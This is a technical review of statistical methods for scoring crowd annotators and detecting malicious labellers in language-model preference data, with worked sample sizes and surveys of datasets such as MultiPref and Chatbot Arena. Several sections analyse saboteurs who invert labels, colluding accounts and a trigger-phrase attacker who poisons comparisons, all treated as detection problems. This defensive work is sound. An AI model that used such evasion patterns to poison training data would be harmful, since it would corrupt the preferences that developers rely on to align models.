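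Many datasets have second labels on only some comparisons. If a fraction f of comparisons has two labels and the rest have one, the probability that a randomly chosen label shares its comparison with another label is 2f/(1 + f). Substituting this probability for ℓ − 1 gives a rough threshold for the number of labels each annotator needs. With f = 10%, the probability is 0.18 and the threshold is about 90 labels, of which about 16 overlap with somebody else's. This calculation is heuristic because the theorem behind the threshold assumes the same number of labels on every comparison.

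The table gives the smallest number of labels per annotator that passes the threshold.

| If everyone is right | q | ℓ = 2 | ℓ = 3 | ℓ = 5 | 10% of comparisons doubled (heuristic) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 85% of the time | 0.5 | 6 | 4 | 3 | about 24 |
| 75% of the time | 0.25 | 18 | 10 | 6 | about 90 |
| 66% of the time | 0.1 | 102 | 52 | 27 | about 550 |

The requirement is very sensitive to quality because q is squared, and q is already an average of squares. If hard prompts lower accuracy from 75% to 66%, the requirement rises almost sixfold.

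Individual scores can still be imprecise above the threshold. With 18 overlaps, the variance formula gives a standard error of 0.46 for an honest annotator whose θ is 0.5. Errors this large are expected near the threshold. With two labels per comparison, the threshold is at about r = 1/q², where the standard error 1/√(rq) equals √q, the typical size of a reliability in the pool. Reducing the standard error to 0.14 takes 200 overlaps, or about 1,100 labels from each person if only 10% of comparisons are labeled twice.

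The threshold also describes the pool as a whole, not each member. A person with five overlaps has a standard error of 0.87 even if all their partners' reliabilities are known exactly, and a high average can hide members with so few overlaps. In simulations by Imamura and colleagues, Dawid and Skene's model recovered labels poorly when most annotators labelled few items, even if a few people labelled many.

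### What Karger, Oh and Shah proved

The theorem of Karger and colleagues covers large datasets with random assignment, in which every comparison gets ℓ labels, every annotator gives r, and the mean reliability μ is positive. Above the threshold, they prove that the share of mislabelled comparisons is at most about e^(−ℓq/(2σ²)), where σ² is never below 3 after many rounds of the algorithm. This final bound depends on the annotators only through q, although μ affects how many rounds are needed.

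This guarantee is too weak to be useful for preference data. With ℓ = 2 and q = 0.25, it only limits the share of mislabelled comparisons to 92%. At this q, the bound falls below 50%, the error rate of coin flips, only with at least 17 labels per comparison. The theorem also bounds only the errors in the labels, not the error in any annotator's score.

The threshold is better supported than the bound. In a simulation with 1,000 comparisons, q = 0.3 and ℓ = r, the algorithm should overtake majority voting just above ℓ = 4.3, and it did so at ℓ = 5. The researchers also recruited 28 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to judge which of two colours was closer to a third. Everyone judged all 50 sets of colours, and the researchers discarded labels at random to imitate sparser data. Here q was about 0.175 and the predicted crossover was near ℓ = 5. The algorithm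 did not overtake majority voting until around ℓ = 8, which is a fair match given that the theory describes very large random graphs and the experiment had only 28 people.

Random assignment seems to be good enough for recovering labels. Karger and colleagues prove that adaptive assignment can't improve how cost scales in the worst case when annotators come and go. However, *Achieving Budget-optimality with Adaptive Schemes in Crowdsourcing* (Khetan and Oh, 2016) reports a significant gain from adaptive assignment when items differ in difficulty.

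### Below the threshold

Karger and colleagues observed that below the threshold, the algorithm's errors increased with every round. They recommend stopping after the first round, when the weights are still at their starting values and the result is essentially a majority vote. They prove an error bound for that single round, but their advice not to continue is based on experiments. They saw similar behaviour with other methods, including EM.

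With two labels per comparison, a majority vote is a weak fallback. It accepts the label when both annotators agree and picks one at random when they don't, so on average it is exactly as accurate as a single label.

A method that can't improve the labels may still provide some information about the annotators. The scores from the first full round of updates are essentially each annotator's agreements minus disagreements, which are on average proportional to θ_i μ. If the pool is mostly honest, these scores still separate honest annotators from malicious ones better than chance, but the standard error is large, about 0.6 with 10 overlaps per annotator. So in a small, mostly honest dataset, it seems better to use plain agreement rates than to keep iterating.

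In a balanced pool, there is no such fallback. Saade, Lelarge and colleagues (2015), in *Spectral Detection in the Censored Block Model*, study a network whose nodes belong to two hidden groups, where each link gives a noisy report of whether its two ends are in the same group. If we take the nodes as annotators and the links as doubly labelled comparisons, this is the one-coin model for a pool in which half the annotators have reliability θ and half have −θ. Their threshold then becomes rq² = 1, where r is the average number of overlaps per annotator. (It has r where the other threshold has r − 1 because the number of overlaps varies from person to person in their network.)

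Earlier researchers proved that no method can sort the nodes better than guessing below this threshold, and Saade and colleagues proved that a spectral method succeeds above it. With θ = 0.5, annotators therefore need more than 16 overlaps on average. With fewer overlaps, a collector would learn practically nothing about which annotators side with each other, even with a million annotators. Even above the threshold, the collector would need other evidence to tell which side is honest.

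### Belief propagation

Karger and colleagues' algorithm is a special case of belief propagation, which passes whole probability distributions around the graph instead of single numbers. Belief propagation starts from a prior, an assumed distribution of reliabilities in the pool. Their simpler algorithm corresponds to an unrealistic prior in which each annotator is either always right or always wrong, with equal probability. With a realistic prior, belief propagation can treat three agreements in a row as weak evidence.

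*Optimal Inference in Crowdsourced Classification via Belief Propagation* (Ok, Oh and colleagues, 2016) proves two results for large random assignments. For any fixed ℓ and r, belief propagation with the correct prior mislabels no more comparisons than either majority voting or Karger and colleagues' algorithm, so a collector who uses it doesn't need to know which side of the threshold the data are on. Once ℓ exceeds a constant that depends on r and the annotators, no method can label more comparisons correctly than belief propagation does.

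The proof of optimality compares belief propagation with a hypothetical estimator that is given the correct answers to all comparisons a certain number of steps away in the graph. If each comparison has enough labels, those labels nearly determine its answer, so the distant answers add almost nothing and the two estimators perform equally well. Two labels are not enough for this, and Ok and colleagues did not prove optimality for small ℓ. In their simulations, belief propagation was close to the best possible for every ℓ and r they tried. Its advantage over majority voting shrank as they moved further below the threshold, so the threshold still indicates how much belief propagation can improve on majority voting.

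People collecting labels don't know the prior on annotator accuracy, so Ok and colleagues estimate it from the labels, run belief propagation, and repeat. In simulations where a quarter of the annotators were right 10% of the time, a quarter guessed, and half were right 90% of the time, two rounds did almost as well as belief propagation with the true prior.

Belief propagation isn't always optimal. Schmidt and Zdeborová (2018), in *Dense Limit of the Dawid-Skene Model for Crowdsourcing and Regions of Sub-optimality*, analyse large pools in which every comparison gets many labels from people who do only slightly better than chance. For balanced pools, their threshold converts to ℓrq² = 1, which matches the earlier condition when ℓ and r are large. But if nearly everyone is a spammer, they find that under some conditions message passing fails even though the data contain enough information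 for good estimates. With between a quarter and four times as many comparisons as annotators, this happened only when fewer than about 5% to 8% of the annotators were informative.

They saw the same effect in simulations of sparse data in which 1% of annotators were informative, where belief propagation gave different answers depending on its starting point. A surplus of honest annotators over malicious ones shrinks the problematic range and can remove it. Few preference datasets can have 95% of annotators guessing, so this failure is probably not a concern in practice.

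### When partners mislead

Pooling across a large group also limits what a few colluders can achieve, provided they can't choose which comparisons they label. In the earlier pool of five, two inverters who copied each other's labels could make the three honest annotators look malicious. Suppose instead that five of the 100 annotators are inverters who copy one another. Under random assignment, only about eight of each inverter's 200 overlaps are with the other four, so copying raises their overall agreement rate only from 38.5% to 40%. Honest annotators agree with the pool about 61% of the time.

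Ma and Olshevsky propose a filter that discards the partners who imply the most extreme values for an annotator's reliability. It gives a stronger guarantee if the agreement rates are exact. When the overlap graph is random, they prove that about ln n + 2F ln ln n partners per annotator are enough to tolerate F corrupt ones, and that a broad class of algorithms fails with slightly fewer. For n = 100 and F = 5, this is about 20 partners, and annotators in the example have about 86. But when two people share two comparisons, their C_ij can only be −1, 0 or 1. Most of the extreme values then come from chance, so the filter would discard honest partners along with corrupt ones.

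A bias that most annotators share is a bigger problem than a few colluders, because adding partners doesn't reduce its effect. Suppose that on 10% of comparisons the worse response is much longer, and that everyone except one careful annotator always chooses it. The careful annotator is right 75% of the time on all comparisons, and the others are right 75% of the time on the remaining 90%. The biased annotators are then right on 67.5% of comparisons overall. They agree with one another 66% of the time, but the careful annotator agrees with them only 59% of the time. Pooling would therefore put the biased annotators' accuracy at about 79% and the careful annotator's at about 65%. More overlap would narrow the error bars around these estimates without correcting them.

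## How many overlapping labels does it take to single out a malicious annotator?

The number of overlapping labels needed to single out a malicious annotator depends mostly on how often that annotator labels maliciously and how much honest annotators differ from one another.

### Testing one person's agreement rate

Suppose a collector flags anyone whose agreement rate falls below some cutoff. The false-alarm rate is the probability that this test flags an honest annotator, and the power is the probability that it flags a malicious one. Assume for now that every honest annotator is right 75% of the time, as in the running example, so two honest annotators agree on 62.5% of the comparisons they share.

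Let a₀ be this honest agreement rate and a₁ the malicious annotator's expected rate. After N overlaps, an honest annotator's observed rate has a standard error of √(a₀(1 − a₀)/N). For a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the cutoff must lie 3.09 standard errors below a₀, since a normally distributed quantity falls further than that below its mean only 0.1% of the time. For 90% power, a₁ must in turn lie 1.28 of the malicious annotator's own standard errors below the cutoff. The gap between a₀ and a₁ has to cover both distances, which gives

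N = [(3.09 √(a₀(1 − a₀)) + 1.28 √(a₁(1 − a₁)))/(a₀ − a₁)]².

An annotator who always inverts their labels agrees on 37.5% of comparisons. Both square roots are 0.484 and the gap is 0.25, so N is about 72, with a cutoff at 45% agreement. An annotator who inverts a share s of their labels has an expected agreement rate of 0.625 − 0.25s. The required overlap is inversely proportional to the square of the gap, so it rises about a hundredfold if the annotator inverts a tenth as many labels.

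| Annotator | Right answers | Agreement with honest annotators | Overlaps needed | Labels needed if 10% of comparisons are doubled | Labels needed if 1% are doubled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knows every answer and always gives the wrong one | 0% | 25% | 30 | 160 | 1,500 |
| Always inverts | 25% | 37.5% | 72 | 390 | 3,600 |
| Spammer, or inverts half | 50% | 50% | 292 | 1,600 | 15,000 |
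| Inverts 30% | 60% | 55% | 809 | 4,500 | 41,000 |
| Inverts 10% | 70% | 60% | 7,200 | 40,000 | 360,000 |

When 10% of comparisons get a label from a second annotator, 18% of labels overlap with another, which is one overlapping label for every 5.5 collected. When 1% get a second label, it is one for about every 50.

(The formula treats agreement counts as normally distributed, which is slightly optimistic when N is small. An exact calculation adds a few overlaps to the 72. The formula also assumes independent overlaps, and so at most two labels per comparison.)

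The test can't flag anyone with fewer than eight shared comparisons. An honest annotator has a 0.104% chance of disagreeing with colleagues on all seven of seven shared comparisons, which is just over the limit. With 20 shared comparisons, the collector can flag annotators who agree with colleagues five times or fewer, but this catches only 18% of inverters.

The number of overlapping labels needed also depends heavily on how accurate the honest annotators are. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) reports that noise in preference labels often exceeds 20%, so 75% accuracy is plausible. If honest annotators were right 87.5% of the time, catching someone who inverts 30% of labels would take about 130 overlaps instead of 809. If they were right 66% of the time, it would take about 5,000. Disagreement with more accurate annotators is more informative, and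 when the malicious annotator is also more accurate, each label they invert is more likely to be wrong.

### Testing everyone in the pool

Collectors usually test every annotator rather than one suspect, so even a small false-alarm rate can produce false accusations. Among 1,000 honest annotators, a rate of 5% flags about 50 people. A rate of 0.1% flags one on average, with a 63% chance of flagging at least one.

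The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable risk by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false flag among 1,000 people below 5%, the collector tests each person at the 0.005% level. This stricter threshold requires only about 40% more overlapping labels, because the probability of a result arising by chance falls quickly as the result becomes more extreme. Catching someone who inverts every label takes about 100 overlaps instead of 72, and catching someone who inverts 30% of labels takes about 1,130 instead of 809.

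Checking the same person repeatedly as labels arrive also raises the chance of a false alarm. A collector can divide the allowed false-alarm rate among a few planned checks or use a sequential test, which allows a check after every overlap. With the same error rates as before, Wald's sequential probability ratio test would need about 46 overlaps on average to reach a decision about an inverter and about 18 to clear an honest annotator.

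The chance that a flag is correct also depends on how common malicious annotators are. Suppose 1% of 10,000 annotators are malicious and the test has 90% power, so it catches 90 of the 100. With a 0.1% false-alarm rate, it also flags about 10 of the 9,900 honest annotators, and a flag is correct 90% of the time. With a 5% false-alarm rate, it flags 495 honest annotators, and a flag is correct only 15% of the time.

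| Share of annotators who are malicious | Flags that are right at a 5% false-alarm rate | At 0.1% | At 0.005% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 67% | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 15% | 90% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 47% | 95% |

The 5% level that many scientific fields use is therefore a poor choice here unless malicious annotators are common. In a typical pool, most annotators flagged at that level would be honest.

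The collector doesn't know the share of malicious annotators in advance, but the data provide some evidence about it, which false discovery control uses to limit the expected share of flags that are wrong. In the standard Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, the collector computes each annotator's p-value, the probability that an honest annotator would have an agreement rate that low, and sorts the p-values in ascending order. With 1,000 annotators and a 10% target, the collector compares the smallest p-value with 0.01%, the second smallest with 0.02%, and so on, and flags everyone up to the last one that passes. If ten annotators have p-values near zero, the cutoff ends up near 0.1%. If a hundred do, it ends up near 1%, because the 10% target allows more false flags when more people are flagged.

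Xu, Xiong and colleagues (2016), in *False Discovery Rate Control and Statistical Quality Assessment of Annotators*, controlled the false discovery rate when identifying annotators who favour the left or right option. Their model gives each annotator a bias term and a decoy term, called a knockoff, which has the same correlations with the rest of the data but no real effect. A fitting procedure then adds terms to the model one at a time, roughly in order of importance. For an unbiased annotator, the real term and the knockoff are equally likely to enter first, so the number of knockoffs that enter before their real counterparts estimates the number of false discoveries.

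In Xu and colleagues' simulations with 150 annotators, 50 of them biased, their method found at least 48 of the biased annotators on average. Between 10% and 13% of its flags were false, close to the 10% target. Their four real datasets had no ground truth, and some of the flags look weak. In a survey about which of two colleges is more attractive, the method flagged 36 of 340 annotators, including one who had judged a single comparison and another who had judged two. In a dataset about reading difficulty, two people had each clicked left six times out of six. The method flagged the one who matched the overall ranking on three comparisons but not the one who matched it on five.

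A false discovery rate of 10% describes the list of flagged annotators as a whole. The strongest cases may be nearly certain and the weakest little better than guesses, so being on the list is a reasonable basis for discarding an annotator's labels but a poor one for dismissing the annotator. Position bias is easier to detect than inversion because it can show up even in comparisons that only one annotator labeled.

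### Where more overlap stops helping

The sample sizes so far assume that all honest annotators are equally accurate. But a malicious annotator who would otherwise be right 75% of the time and inverts 30% of their labels has 60% accuracy, and a weak but honest annotator can have the same accuracy. Under the one-coin model, both produce labels with the same distribution. More overlap would make the accuracy estimate more precise, but it wouldn't show whether the annotator is malicious or weak.

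Suppose honest accuracy has a mean of 75% and a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and roughly follows a normal curve. Agreement with partners at θ = 0.5 halves such differences, so honest agreement rates have a standard deviation of 2.5 points even with unlimited overlap. The variance of an honest annotator's observed rate becomes

a₀(1 − a₀)/N + 0.025².

Only the first term shrinks as N grows, so at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the cutoff can never rise above the agreement rate of an annotator with 59.5% accuracy. The table assumes that malicious annotators vary in underlying skill as much as honest ones do.

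| Annotator | Overlaps for 90% power if honest accuracy is always 75% | Overlaps if it varies by 5 points | Share caught with unlimited overlap if it varies by 5 points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always inverts | 72 | 89 | Nearly all |
| Spammer | 292 | 590 | All |
| Inverts 30% | 809 | Impossible | 41% |
| Inverts 10% | 7,200 | Impossible | 0.5% |

If a collector ignores the variation in accuracy among honest annotators, the false-alarm rate will rise as the data grow. With 809 overlapping labels per annotator and a cutoff that assumes every honest annotator is 75% accurate, the rate is about 4% instead of 0.1%. With 7,200 overlapping labels, it is about 25%, because the test can then distinguish 70% accuracy from 75%, and many honest annotators are right only 70% of the time.

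The accuracy of honest annotators may vary by much more than 5 points. Ma and Olshevsky list error rates for workers in 14 crowdsourcing datasets. In one called Bird, 39 people labelled the same 108 items, and their error rates ranged from 11% to 68%. If the rates were normally distributed, that range would imply a standard deviation of about 13 points. Chance alone would produce a standard deviation of 4 or 5 points, and removing that variance leaves a real spread of roughly 12 points. If preference annotators with a mean accuracy of 75% varied that much, a test at 0.1% would fail to flag even a spammer. Trained annotators probably vary less, especially after screening, and a normal curve overstates how many honest people do worse than guessing. Still, a collector needs to estimate the spread before choosing a cutoff.

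In *Identifying Unreliable and Adversarial Workers in Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks*, Jagabathula, Subramanian and Venkataraman (2017) analyze one setting where honest workers follow the one-coin model and adversaries give the same answer to every task. They prove that if honest workers form a large enough majority and the number of labels per worker grows with the logarithm of the number of workers, their algorithm eventually classifies all the adversaries correctly, along with every honest worker of above-average reliability. It still misclassifies some less reliable honest workers, however large the dataset becomes. They argue that these errors are unavoidable because such workers are hard to distinguish from adversaries.

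A collector who only wants to remove harmful labels needs fewer overlapping labels, because they don't have to tell malice from honest error. An honest annotator who is right 60% of the time and a saboteur with the same accuracy add wrong labels at the same rate. Telling them apart matters if the saboteur chooses which labels to get wrong, or if the collector plans to punish the annotator instead of just giving their labels less weight.

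### Attackers who misbehave only some of the time

An attacker who inverts a smaller share of labels is harder to catch and can reverse more labels before the test is likely to detect them. A full inverter has reversed 72 overlapping labels after 72 overlaps, someone who inverts 30% has reversed about 240 after 809, and someone who inverts 10% has reversed about 720 after 7,200. If 10% of comparisons are labelled twice, also counting the attacker's reversed labels on the other comparisons makes each figure more than five times as high.

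Public leaderboards for language models also need to detect malicious voters. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes a website where visitors enter a prompt and vote for the better of two responses from unnamed models. Its test for anomalous users compares each vote with earlier votes on the same pair of models. The p-value for a vote is approximately the share of earlier votes that were at least as favourable to the second model. The test combines a user's p-values with Fisher's method, which adds up −2 ln p over all their votes, and checks the total at five randomly chosen points. Each check uses a fifth of the overall false-alarm rate, and the random timing makes the checks harder for users to plan around. *SciArena* (2025), a similar platform for questions about scientific literature, uses the same test.

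The test doesn't need two people to judge the same responses, because the same models appear repeatedly. But when every vote must pick one of the two models, the formula gives each vote for the first model a p-value of 1, so the test can detect unusual support only for the second.

The site's researchers evaluated the test on 25 users whose prompts were repetitive or meaningless and 25 normal users with at least 50 votes each. At a nominal false-alarm rate of 10%, it flagged 14 people, and 13 of these flags were right. It missed the other 12 anomalous users, who did not always behave abnormally. Half of this sample was anomalous, which is far more than on most platforms. If 1% of users were anomalous and the error rates stayed the same, only about 12% of flags would be right. (This is a rough figure, since it relies on one false alarm among 25 people.)

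*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) tested a defence against attackers who try to recognise a target model's responses and always vote for that model. The defender calculates how likely a normal user would be to cast the same series of votes, simulates many normal series, and flags the user if fewer than 1% of them are as unlikely. This test caught attackers who voted at random whenever the target model was absent, but not those who followed the public ranking on those votes. The researchers proposed adding random noise to the leaderboard shown to users, so that attackers would imitate the wrong ranking. With more noise, the test caught more attackers, but the leaderboard became less accurate.

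Malicious preference annotators can blend in without a public ranking by judging most comparisons honestly, and they can also divide the work among several accounts. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) notes that strategic voting remains hard to detect when a group shares it or a user manipulates only some of their votes. For example, ten accounts with 50 overlaps each could supply 500 reversed overlapping labels, though each account would fall short of the 72-overlap requirement.

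An attacker who reverses labels only when a trigger phrase appears is easier to catch if the collector can guess the phrase. Suppose it appears in one comparison in ten. The attacker reverses every label on those comparisons, so 72 overlaps there, or about 720 in total, are enough, compared with 7,200 if the collector tests all comparisons together. A collector who doesn't know the phrase could test 1,000 annotators on each of 10,000 candidate phrases. With a Bonferroni correction for all 10 million tests, catching the attacker would take roughly 200 overlaps on comparisons containing the phrase, or 2,000 in total. But a trigger that appears in one comparison in a thousand would require 72,000 overlaps from that annotator even if the collector knew the phrase. Honest annotators may also do badly on the phrase's subject, so a low agreement rate on those comparisons would still need a closer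 look.

### Experiments on removing bad annotators

Most experiments measure whether the final labels or rankings improve, which is easier than identifying individuals. Shejole and colleagues added artificial spammers and inverters to a dataset in which 4,091 people had made 250,249 judgements about which of two faces was older. The artificial annotators made up as much as 44% of the resulting pool. With them included, methods that estimate each person's competence ranked the faces more accurately than methods that don't. The researchers knew which annotators were artificial and could have counted how many their method identified, but they reported only the quality of the ranking. Without the artificial annotators, estimating competence made little difference, as their method ordered 79.2% of pairs correctly and a plain Bradley-Terry model ordered 79.0% correctly.

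Jagabathula and colleagues removed suspect workers from five real crowdsourcing datasets. For every item on which workers disagreed, their "soft-penalty" algorithm assigns one penalty point to each of the two answers and splits it equally among the workers who gave that answer. If nine people vote for A and one votes for B, the nine get 1/9 of a point each and the dissenter gets a whole point. A worker's score is their average penalty over the disputed items. Removing up to ten of the workers scored worst by this algorithm or a second one raised the accuracy of the recovered labels by 9.8% on average, across six methods of combining labels. This is good evidence that the removed workers' labels were harmful, but it does not show how many of those workers were malicious.

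The scores become much less useful with two labels per comparison. Every disagreement is one against one, so both annotators get a whole point, and everyone's average is 1 however they label. The second algorithm gives each side's whole point to one representative and adds up the points instead of averaging them. With two labels, this counts each person's disagreements, so it will tend to flag whoever labels the most. A collector with sparse data would do better with an ordinary agreement rate.

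*Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) reports a more direct test on two datasets in which earlier researchers had used several kinds of quality checks to identify real spammers. The first, DICES-350, contains harmful-language ratings of the same 350 items by 123 people, 19 of them spammers. In the second, 207 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, 40 of them spammers, answered 16 questions about their experiences. The researchers ranked annotators by three scores and removed those at the bottom. The scores were average agreement with other people (corrected for chance), the competence estimate from a latent-truth model called MACE, and a quality score called CrowdTruth.

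None of the scores found most of the spammers without also removing many genuine annotators. On DICES-350, agreement and MACE worked best with cutoffs that removed only the lowest-scoring 2% to 4% of annotators. On the Mechanical Turk survey, no cutoff classified annotators more accurately than removing nobody. Removing people improves this accuracy whenever more than half of them are spammers, so no cutoff removed more spammers than genuine annotators.

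Every pair of annotators in DICES-350 shared 350 items, so small overlaps can't explain the result there. Most of the spammers had answer patterns within the normal range. The few who stood out tended to give nearly the same answer every time, while agreement scores work best against people who answer at random. Both tasks were about opinions, so honest annotators also disagreed a lot. Detection should be easier when one response is clearly better, but many preference datasets mix prompts like that with matters of opinion.

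### Malice, error and taste

An annotator's agreement rate doesn't show why they disagree with their colleagues, even when it is very low and chance can't explain it. Suppose most annotators prefer thorough responses, one prefers concise ones, and this difference decides 30% of comparisons. If the annotator who prefers concise responses otherwise judges as well as everyone else, their agreement rate will be 55%, the same as for a saboteur who inverts 30% of their labels.

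On subjective prompts, even careful people may hardly agree. In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) had four computer science students compare responses to open-ended questions, with unlimited time and clear guidelines. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), ranged from about −0.12 to 0.27, depending on the models and the aspect of quality. With two equally common options, the honest annotators in the running example would score a kappa of 0.25. At a kappa of 0.1, catching a full inverter would take about 470 overlaps instead of 72. Zhao and colleagues warn that malicious users of a public leaderboard could choose such prompts to hide their votes. They suggest comparing how each user ranks the models overall, since people who disagree about single responses often agree on which models are better.

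Experts disagree too, though less. In *Chatbot Arena*, graduate students checked the facts in 160 pairs of responses for each of two pairs of models. Two students agreed on 90% of comparisons for one pair of models and 79% for the other. They disagreed mostly because some prompts had no single right answer. Ordinary users agreed with these experts on 73% to 83% of comparisons. The researchers attribute most of the difference to users making mistakes or missing factual errors, so the difference can arise without malice.

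Removing annotators who differ from the rest can also change the conclusions people draw from a dataset about human preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues removed annotators with highly inconsistent ratings and found that the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Fleisig and colleagues found that all their filters eventually moved the average rating away from that of the genuine annotators. They recommend removing fewer than 5% of annotators when variation in opinion matters.

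A collector who has flagged someone therefore needs other evidence before treating them as malicious. Fleisig and colleagues suggest checking how long the person spends on each item and how often earlier clients accepted their work. The software may even have caused the suspicious pattern. In an experiment on image quality, Xu and colleagues flagged 20 annotators for one set of images, and 13 of them had chosen the left image every time. The researchers then found that the website selected the left button by default. These annotators were probably careless, but the default made them look like a group with a shared bias.

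## Do existing preference datasets have enough overlap?

To score annotators from a published dataset, an analyst needs comparisons with several labels each, enough such comparisons for each annotator, and a record of who gave each label. Most public preference datasets lack at least one of these.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) presents Meta's Community Alignment dataset and compares it with two older datasets, HH-RLHF and PRISM. HH-RLHF is Anthropic's collection of comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness. In PRISM, people from many countries held conversations with language models and rated the responses. The table adds MultiPref, which Huang and colleagues used, and Nvidia's HelpSteer2. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) describes HelpSteer2's annotator pool.

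| Dataset | Comparisons | Labels per comparison | Annotators | Labels per annotator | Annotator identities released |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HH-RLHF | 169,352 | 1 | 115 | About 1,470 (average) | No |
| PRISM | 27,172 | 1 | 1,500 | 19 (median) | Yes |
| Community Alignment | 233,319 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts | 3,603 | 67 (median) | Yes |
| HelpSteer2 | About 12,000 | 3 to 5 | About 1,000 | 36 to 60 (average) | No |
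| MultiPref | 10,461 | 4 | 227 | 184 (average) | Yes |

(Community Alignment's annotators pick the best of four responses, and the table counts each pick as one comparison.)

HH-RLHF has by far the most labels per person, but nobody can use them to score annotators, because each comparison has one label and the release doesn't say whose it is. PRISM identifies its annotators, but Jha (2026) points out in *Whose Gold?* that it assigns each conversation to one participant, so no two people judged the same responses. Chatbot Arena has the same limitation, since visitors vote on responses to prompts they wrote themselves. Agreement rates can't be calculated for any of these datasets, however large they grow.

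HelpSteer2 has the opposite problem. Nvidia first released only average scores and later added the individual ones (*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, 2025), but the release still has no annotator identities. With identities, an analyst might have been able to find people who inverted every label. In a pool like the running example, finding them with a 0.1% false-alarm rate and 90% power takes roughly 45 labels per person when each comparison has three labels, and 30 when each has five. The average HelpSteer2 annotator gave about 36 labels if most comparisons had three, which would be slightly too few, or about 60 if most had five, which would be more than enough.

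Its successor, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), also has three to five annotators per comparison, but it drops comparisons on which even the three closest scores were more than two points apart. For the rest, it averages the three closest scores to get the label. This may be sensible for training, but it discards evidence about the annotators, because malicious annotators can be detected mainly by their disagreements with others. If a dataset kept only unanimous comparisons, every annotator would appear perfect.

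Community Alignment includes annotator identities and some overlap, but few overlapping labels per annotator. Ten labels on each of 2,582 prompts make 25,820 labels, or about seven per annotator. Prompts with more than ten labels would raise this figure, but detecting an annotator who inverts every label would take about 20 such labels, even if there were only two options and honest annotators were right 75% of the time. The dataset is also a poor fit for models that assume one correct answer. Zhang, Milli and colleagues wanted to measure how much preferences differ, so they had a language model write responses that represent diverse values. One of their examples is a grieving user whom some annotators would want to comfort with religion and others without it, so an annotator in the minority on that prompt hasn't made a mistake.

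Companies know who labelled what in their own data, so missing annotator identities are mainly a problem for outside researchers. Those researchers also can't check whether the companies' data have enough overlap. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* cites an analysis which found that developers of major models virtually stopped reporting annotators' backgrounds and training after 2022.

### How much MultiPref could show

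MultiPref is the best public candidate. Two ordinary crowdworkers and two screened experts labelled each comparison, for a total of 41,844 labels. Each label overlaps with three others, so an average annotator has a total overlap of about 550, although two annotators share only 2.4 comparisons on average. If q is 0.25, as in the running example, (ℓ − 1)(r − 1)q² is about 34, far above the threshold of 1 at which pooling starts to help.

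The running example seems fairly realistic for this dataset. Jha found that the two experts on a comparison disagreed 50.1% of the time. Suppose each annotator is right with probability p, a tie counts as a third label, and errors fall equally on the two wrong labels. Two annotators then agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²/2,

which is one half when p is 2/3. On a scale from 0 for guessing to 1 for perfect accuracy, that is 0.5, the same as θ for an honest annotator in the running example.

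With four labels per comparison and θ = 0.5, the two-option formulas give a standard error of about 0.10 for an annotator with 184 labels. Detecting someone who always inverts their labels takes about 35 labels, someone who guesses about 140, and someone who inverts 30% of their labels about 380. The average MultiPref annotator has therefore given enough labels to detect constant inversion or guessing, but not 30% inversion.

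Many annotators give far fewer labels than average. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) looked for people with at least 50 labels before a cutoff date and at least 10 after it. Only 80 of the 227 qualified. Some of the others may have worked only before or only after the cutoff, but many probably gave few labels.

The model's assumption of independent errors is more plausible than Jha's main results might suggest. Jha compared the experts with the crowdworkers on the 2,885 comparisons where the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers did too. The groups gave different labels on 23.6% of these and named opposite winners on 9.2%, which Jha takes as evidence that it matters which group a developer hires. But if all four annotators were equally accurate, with p = 2/3 and independent errors, the groups would still give different labels on about 20%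 and name opposite winners on about 7%. Most of the observed difference could therefore be ordinary error, so a single model for both groups is a reasonable start.

Jha also found that labels in MultiPref favour response B over response A by 1.78 to 1. Excluding ties, someone who always clicked B would match about 64% of other people's labels. That is slightly more than the 62.5% agreement between honest annotators in the running example, so this person would look reliable on agreement rates alone. Estimating a full confusion matrix avoids the problem, because it would show that this person is right whenever B is better and wrong otherwise.

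### Huang and colleagues' scores

Huang and colleagues fitted such matrices to MultiPref's helpfulness labels, using Dawid and Skene's model with three possible labels. They turned each matrix into a single score by averaging its diagonal:

score = (C_AA + C_tie,tie + C_BB)/3,

where C_AA is the probability that the annotator reports A when A is correct, and so on. The scores were roughly normally distributed around a mean of 0.646, with most annotators between 0.5 and 0.8 and a long tail below 0.4.

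Someone who guesses scores one third, because their three diagonal entries are how often they report A, tie and B, and these add up to 1. If we rescale the scores so that guessing is 0 and perfect accuracy is 1, the mean of 0.646 becomes 0.47, close to the 0.5 implied by the experts' agreement rate. A score of 0.4 becomes 0.1, so the people in the tail look hardly better than guessers.

An annotator who deliberately swaps A and B can have the same average as one who guesses at random. Suppose an annotator judges correctly two thirds of the time, with errors spread evenly, but swaps A and B when reporting and reports ties honestly. This annotator reports A in only one sixth of the comparisons where A is better, and likewise for B. The average is (1/6 + 2/3 + 1/6)/3, or one third, which is also what a guesser scores. The difference would be visible in the full matrix, because this annotator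 reports B in two thirds of the comparisons where A is better. An analyst looking for saboteurs should therefore check how often each annotator confuses A with B instead of relying on the average.

Huang and colleagues found that most people in the tail had labelled very few comparisons, and the three-way average makes this problem worse. Their model classed 29% of MultiPref's comparisons as ties, so for someone with ten labels, a third of the score depends on about three comparisons. Even with an answer key, a score based on ten labels would have a standard error of about 0.15.

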